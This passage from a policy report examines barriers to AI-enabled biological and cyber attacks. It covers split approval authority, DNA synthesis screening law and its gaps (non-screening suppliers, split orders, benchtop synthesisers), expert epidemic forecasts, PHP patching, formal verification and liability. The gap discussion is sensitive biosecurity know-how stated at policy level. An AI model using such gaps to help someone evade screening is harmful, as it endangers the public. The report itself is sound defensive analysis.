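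Classified programmes need assessors too, but those assessors must have security clearance. The agency under examination often controls who gets access, so it can indefinitely delay an inspector it does not want. A legislature could prevent this by obtaining security clearances for a small technical staff of its own.

### Splitting authority

An organisation can also prevent anyone from using a dangerous system alone. Its software could require several people in different departments to approve each request to remove a model's safeguards, copy its weights or use it on a new group of people. Stix and colleagues recommend that AI companies divide authority in a similar way, with one body supervising internal use from day to day and a separate board overseeing that body's decisions.

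Suppose one approver in twenty would go along with an abuse. A rule requiring three independent approvals would then fail once in 8,000 attempts (0.05³ = 0.000125). But if a single leader appoints all three approvers and has a one-in-ten chance of choosing loyalists who would approve the abuse, the rule would fail at least one time in ten. Splitting authority therefore protects much better against a lone employee than against whoever appoints the approvers.

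Oversight can constrain subordinates without constraining the person in charge. Two officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile from an American silo, but the president alone can give the order. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Whatever the merits of the dismissal, it shows that a board with formal authority may be unable to enforce its decisions.

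At least one of the approvers should therefore be someone the leader can neither appoint nor dismiss. For surveillance, that could be a judge who approves each new category of targets. For an AI company, it could be a regulator who must agree before the company removes safeguards from its strongest model. Outside approval takes time, which a military commander under attack may not have, so the rule needs an exception for emergencies. A leader planning to seize power would have a strong reason to declare an emergency, so the exception should expire within days unless the outside approver renews it.

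## Barriers outside the AI system

Monitoring chatbots, controlling chips and inspecting AI companies all require somebody to see or restrict the AI. But someone who plans a biological attack on a private laptop still needs biological materials, and someone who runs a hacking agent at home still has to break into another organisation's computers. The people who sell those materials or defend those computers can stop an attack without knowing that AI was involved. They can lower B, the harm that unstopped attempts would cause, even if nobody can see any of the dangerous AI use (v = 0).

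### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues use the term "adaptation" for measures that reduce the harm from an AI capability without changing who has it. These measures include avoidance, which makes a harmful use harder or more costly to attempt; defence, which makes an attempt less likely to succeed; and remedy, which limits the damage from an attempt that has succeeded.

| | Biological attack | Cyberattack |
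|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | A supplier refuses to make dangerous DNA for a stranger | Countries agree to track and prosecute each other's hackers |
| Defence | Masks and air filters keep a released virus from infecting people | A hospital fixes a software flaw before an attacker uses it |
| Remedy | Doctors spot the outbreak early and isolate the first patients | Backup power and rehearsed repairs keep the hospital open |

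Several imperfect barriers can together prevent most of the harm. If avoidance stopped 70% of attempts, defence stopped 70% of the rest, and remedy prevented 70% of the damage from those that succeeded, 2.7% of the harm would remain (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). The real figure would probably be higher, because an attacker skilled enough to get past one barrier is more likely to get past the next.

### How suppliers screen orders for DNA

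Biologists often order DNA online. The customer sends a sequence as a string of letters, and the supplier makes the molecule and ships it. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), scientists built poliovirus this way in 2002, and by the mid-2000s private groups had developed screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily.

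The supplier first runs the order through software that looks for "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. A match does not prove that anything is wrong, because harmless microbes share genes with dangerous ones, and a vaccine researcher may need part of a dangerous virus. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) explained that the American framework of 2024 allowed suppliers to exempt matching sequences that posed no known risk.

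If the match is a real concern, the supplier checks who the customer is, where they work and whether they have a good reason to want the sequence. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* describes US health department guidance that extends this check to everyone who will receive the DNA, including the end user, and recommends keeping records of each transfer. The supplier can then ship the order, refuse it or report it to the authorities.

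The checks on the sequence and on the customer depend on each other. Software cannot tell a terrorist from a vaccine researcher who orders the same sequence, and a supplier could not afford to investigate every customer who orders something harmless.

### The law in the United States, Britain and the European Union

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes screening a legal requirement for part of the American market. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Once the policy takes full effect in October 2027, anyone with federal funding for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), check their customers, report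 flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

Under the previous framework, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now set standards and verify the screening services, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. NIST will also test suppliers' and screeners' defences, but all its duties under the policy depend on available funding.

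The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, who can still buy from a supplier that does not check its customers. Two bills in Congress would close this gap. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would order the Commerce Department to regulate suppliers directly. A House bill has been in committee since August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). If the bills do not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Major American suppliers support a law that covers the whole market, since companies that pay for screening now compete with others that skip it.

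The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, issued in 2024, covers everyone who sells or uses synthetic DNA in the country, but it is voluntary. In August 2026, The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported that ministers were considering a law that would require suppliers to check customers and report suspicious orders.

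Screening practice is uneven in the European Union. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares three ways to expand screening: voluntary guidance, conditions on EU research funding and procurement, and mandatory EU-wide regulation.

American rules may influence foreign suppliers sooner than an international agreement would. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that companies abroad may adopt screening to keep access to American customers. That incentive is weak for a supplier with no federally funded customers.

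### Gaps in screening

When screening is voluntary, attackers can look for a supplier that does not screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets goals for 2030 that more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and nine in ten of those caught the order, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would have a 72% chance of being detected, but one who knew which suppliers did not screen could order from them undetected.

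Monrad and colleagues therefore also want it to be hard to tell which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. The American government's list of approved suppliers could make this easier to tell, because a company's absence may suggest that the company does not screen. Researchers need the list to obey the policy, so the best solution is to make screening compulsory for every supplier.

An attacker might also split an order among several suppliers so that none of them sees enough to recognise it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed out this problem with the new policy. The Senate bill would have suppliers support a way of detecting split orders that protects customers' privacy, according to PolicyRisk's summary (2026). Such a system works only if most suppliers take part.

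Benchtop synthesisers make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no outside supplier is involved. The new American policy requires new machines to refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. It encourages, but does not require, manufacturers to buy back or replace the many machines that laboratories already own. In the Science interview that 王 reports, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University also said that people can modify DNA without having it synthesised from scratch.

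Governments and suppliers will also have to keep updating their screening as AI design tools improve, as NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* makes clear.

Even with these gaps, screening is well suited to stopping the people whom AI might newly make dangerous. In Righetti's estimates, most of the people added by AI coaching have no doctorate in laboratory biology, and many of them would have no laboratory to name when a supplier asked. A trained biologist at a university would pass the customer check much more easily.

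### Early detection and stockpiles

If someone does release a virus, the number of deaths depends heavily on how quickly doctors notice the outbreak. If infections doubled every five days, recognising it 20 days earlier would mean starting the response with one sixteenth as many cases.

Doctors usually test for diseases they already suspect, so they can miss an unfamiliar one. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a patient's sample and can reveal a microbe that nobody was looking for. King's College London's *Britain's biological security strategy* reports that this testing is spreading from a handful of National Health Service trusts, which run public hospitals, towards thirty. It could identify a new pathogen in the first patients if they go to a hospital that offers the test.

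A warning is of little use if hospitals then run out of equipment. Good masks protect against almost any airborne virus, including a new one, while a stored vaccine helps only against the disease it was designed for. Stockpiles also need constant replacement. The United States used many of its masks in the 2009 influenza pandemic, did not fully replace them and ran short in 2020.

Gronvall considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also save lives in a natural pandemic. In October, Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to strengthen its resilience to biological threats, backed by up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

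### Expert forecasts of epidemic risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that gives the most detailed estimate of how much these safeguards might help. The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 top generalist forecasters, how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

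The median expert put the risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% for the year, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If the risk stayed constant, an epidemic would occur about once in 330 years at the lower rate and once in 67 years at the higher one. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the virologists by April 2025. Most participants had thought AI would not do so until after 2030.

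The experts also considered safeguards in a different scenario, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk in that scenario was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if frontier models were closed and had safeguards against jailbreaking, and if major economies required DNA suppliers to screen both customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points).

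Neither condition holds in December 2026. Open-weight models trail the frontier by only months, and no American law requires every supplier to screen. The 0.4% figure is for both measures combined, so it does not show what screening would achieve if powerful models were freely available.

Checking a forecast of 0.3% a year would take centuries. The experts were also badly wrong about when AI would pass the virology test, and Active Site's laboratory trial later suggested that AI with high scores on such tests may not make novices much more capable. The forecasts therefore cannot establish that the risk has risen fivefold.

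The estimates are more useful for deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost. Cutting the annual risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people by 0.85 percentage points would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. If the experts overestimated the reduction tenfold, the safeguard would still prevent at least 85, which could justify a modest charge on DNA orders. The experts in the study also think physical controls and AI safeguards can work together, and that judgment is a better basis for policy than any single percentage.

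### The race to fix PHP

Defenders against cyberattacks have to fix flaws before attackers use them. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

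Once a fix is published, anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed, so sites need to install the fix before attackers exploit the flaw. In this case, word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before sites could be repaired. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). This protected them but kept some visitors out, which a news site can tolerate for a day more easily than a hospital can.

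By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The emergency measures may have worked, or attackers may have been slower than people feared. Five days is also too short to rule out undetected break-ins.

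AI helped the defenders by finding the flaws first, but it could not install the fixes on other people's servers. Suppose a million servers needed a fix and their owners fixed half of the remaining ones each week. After four weeks, 62,500 would still be vulnerable, and an attacker with AI agents could search for all of them at once.

### Machine-checked proofs for 123 software libraries

Defenders would not have to win this race if the software had no such flaws. Ordinary testing cannot guarantee that, because testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs. Even a 32-byte input has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, and a computer can check each step of the proof.

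Such proofs used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs. Anthropic ran the project with partners including Theorem and announced it on 22 October.

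Proving that a flaw does not exist helps only defenders, whereas skill at finding flaws also helps attackers. Verification is therefore one of the more promising ways for AI to favour defence.

Each proof covers only one property under stated conditions. One set shows that certain test programs, built from a library for RISC-V chips, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size. The proofs cover only programs that do one thing at a time, and they do not rule out a program giving confidential files to the wrong person. An attacker could also study the bugs that Claude repaired and use them against anyone still running the old version.

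### Old equipment and slow updates

A fix or a proof protects only people who run the corrected software. A hospital scanner may work well for 15 years, long after the manufacturer has stopped updating the computer inside it. Engineers at a power station may have to wait months for a planned shutdown to change a controller. They must also test the change first, because a faulty update could cause a blackout.

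The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England, although Microsoft had released a fix for its supported systems two months earlier. A better tool for finding flaws would not have helped those hospitals, since Microsoft had already found the flaw that WannaCry exploited.

For such organisations, money and staff may do more good than a better model. A hospital that can't replace an old scanner can disconnect it from the internet or let it communicate with only one other machine. It can also practise working without its computers and keep backups that an intruder can't reach. These measures help even if the attacker knows of a flaw that nobody else has found.

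### Resilience or extraordinary restrictions

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that governments should invest heavily in measures like these before they impose extraordinary restrictions on AI companies. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unexpected dangers may justify stopping companies from selling some products.

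Kapoor and Narayanan consider a restriction more extraordinary if it acts on predicted rather than demonstrated harm, limits people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that nuclear nonproliferation has been enormously costly, but that governments could at least partly enforce it because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. A government determined to contain AI capabilities would have to license releases and restrict open-weight models, and might later try to control the movement of researchers. Toner reaches a similar conclusion from the falling cost of AI. Kapoor and Narayanan add that the next powerful technology could bring demands for the same powers.

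Encryption is a historical example. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

Kapoor and Narayanan use cybersecurity as their example of resilience. When malicious programs called worms began to spread across the internet, software companies paid people to report flaws and improved their operating systems, and nobody restricted access to computers. Automated tools have long been better than people at finding certain flaws, and anyone can download them. These tools helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful and that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

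The argument for barriers outside the AI system is strong for harms with a physical bottleneck, such as an engineered epidemic. Even with perfect instructions from an AI, an attacker still needs DNA, equipment and practical skill, and a DNA supplier can refuse an order whichever model the attacker used. Screening DNA orders also burdens far fewer people than controlling everyone's access to AI.

However, compulsory screening of DNA orders has some of the features that Kapoor and Narayanan call extraordinary. It acts on a predicted harm and restricts suppliers who have done nothing wrong. This suggests that how well a measure works and how much it burdens people matter more than whether it counts as resilience or restriction. A single failure could also kill millions of people, so there is a case for both screening DNA orders and delaying the release of a model that could coach an attacker.

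A cyberattack has no comparable bottleneck. The attacker needs only a computer, a model and an internet connection, so protection depends almost entirely on the victims' own defences. The comparison with older tools is also weaker than it looks, because those tools found flaws for a person to use, while GPT-6.2 Astra took over an entire test network by itself.

Kapoor and Narayanan recognise that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. As with Toner's adaptation buffer, the extra time would help the weakest hospitals only if a government paid for their repairs before it ran out.

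The essay also explains why governments have neglected resilience. Resilience requires legislators to provide money and many agencies to work together, whereas a president can restrict one AI company with a single order. Kapoor and Narayanan think the American government is poor at this kind of cooperation but should improve, since it will need the same ability for other technologies. This is a fair long-term goal, but depending on it makes their plan less reliable against attacks that could come next year.

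### Criminal penalties and liability

Bernardi and colleagues class punishment as avoidance because the threat of it deters people before they commit a crime. When the threat fails, criminal law can still help if the police can identify the offender.

Criminal law lets the authorities act before anyone gets hurt. US federal law, for example, makes it a crime to attempt or conspire to develop a biological weapon, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. If a DNA supplier reports a suspicious order and investigators uncover a plot, they can make arrests before an attack takes place. Imprisoning a member of a ransomware gang also stops that person from attacking another hospital.

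Barriers outside the AI system can also help investigators identify attackers. Investigators may find no record of what someone asked a model on a private laptop, but a DNA supplier's records will show who placed an order in the previous eight years. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution, which means establishing who was responsible for a biological attack, as a deterrent in its own right.

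Civil liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, matters mainly to companies whose carelessness helped an attacker, such as a supplier that ignored an obvious warning or a software company that did not fix a known flaw. It rarely matters to attackers, who could not pay for a disaster. Newsroom America reported in November that a White House task force on AI had made recommendations on liability for cyberattacks.

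Liability is harder to set for developers of open-weight models. If they had to pay for every crime committed with a model they no longer controlled, few would publish one. A court could instead ask whether the developer had taken reasonable care, for example by testing what a modified version could do before releasing the weights. Victims would still have to prove which model the attacker used, and that may be impossible if the attacker ran it privately.

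Liability also works poorly when the harm is far larger than the company. A DNA supplier worth $20 million can lose no more than that, whether an epidemic kills a thousand people or a million. Fines for skipping a required check avoid this problem because the government can impose them before any harm occurs. The Senate's screening bill would allow civil penalties of up to $750,000 for a company. If a supplier saved $100,000 a year by not screening, and inspectors had a one-in-ten chance of catching it each year, its expected annual fine would be at most $75,000, less than it saved. If that chance doubled, the maximum fine would make screening cheaper.
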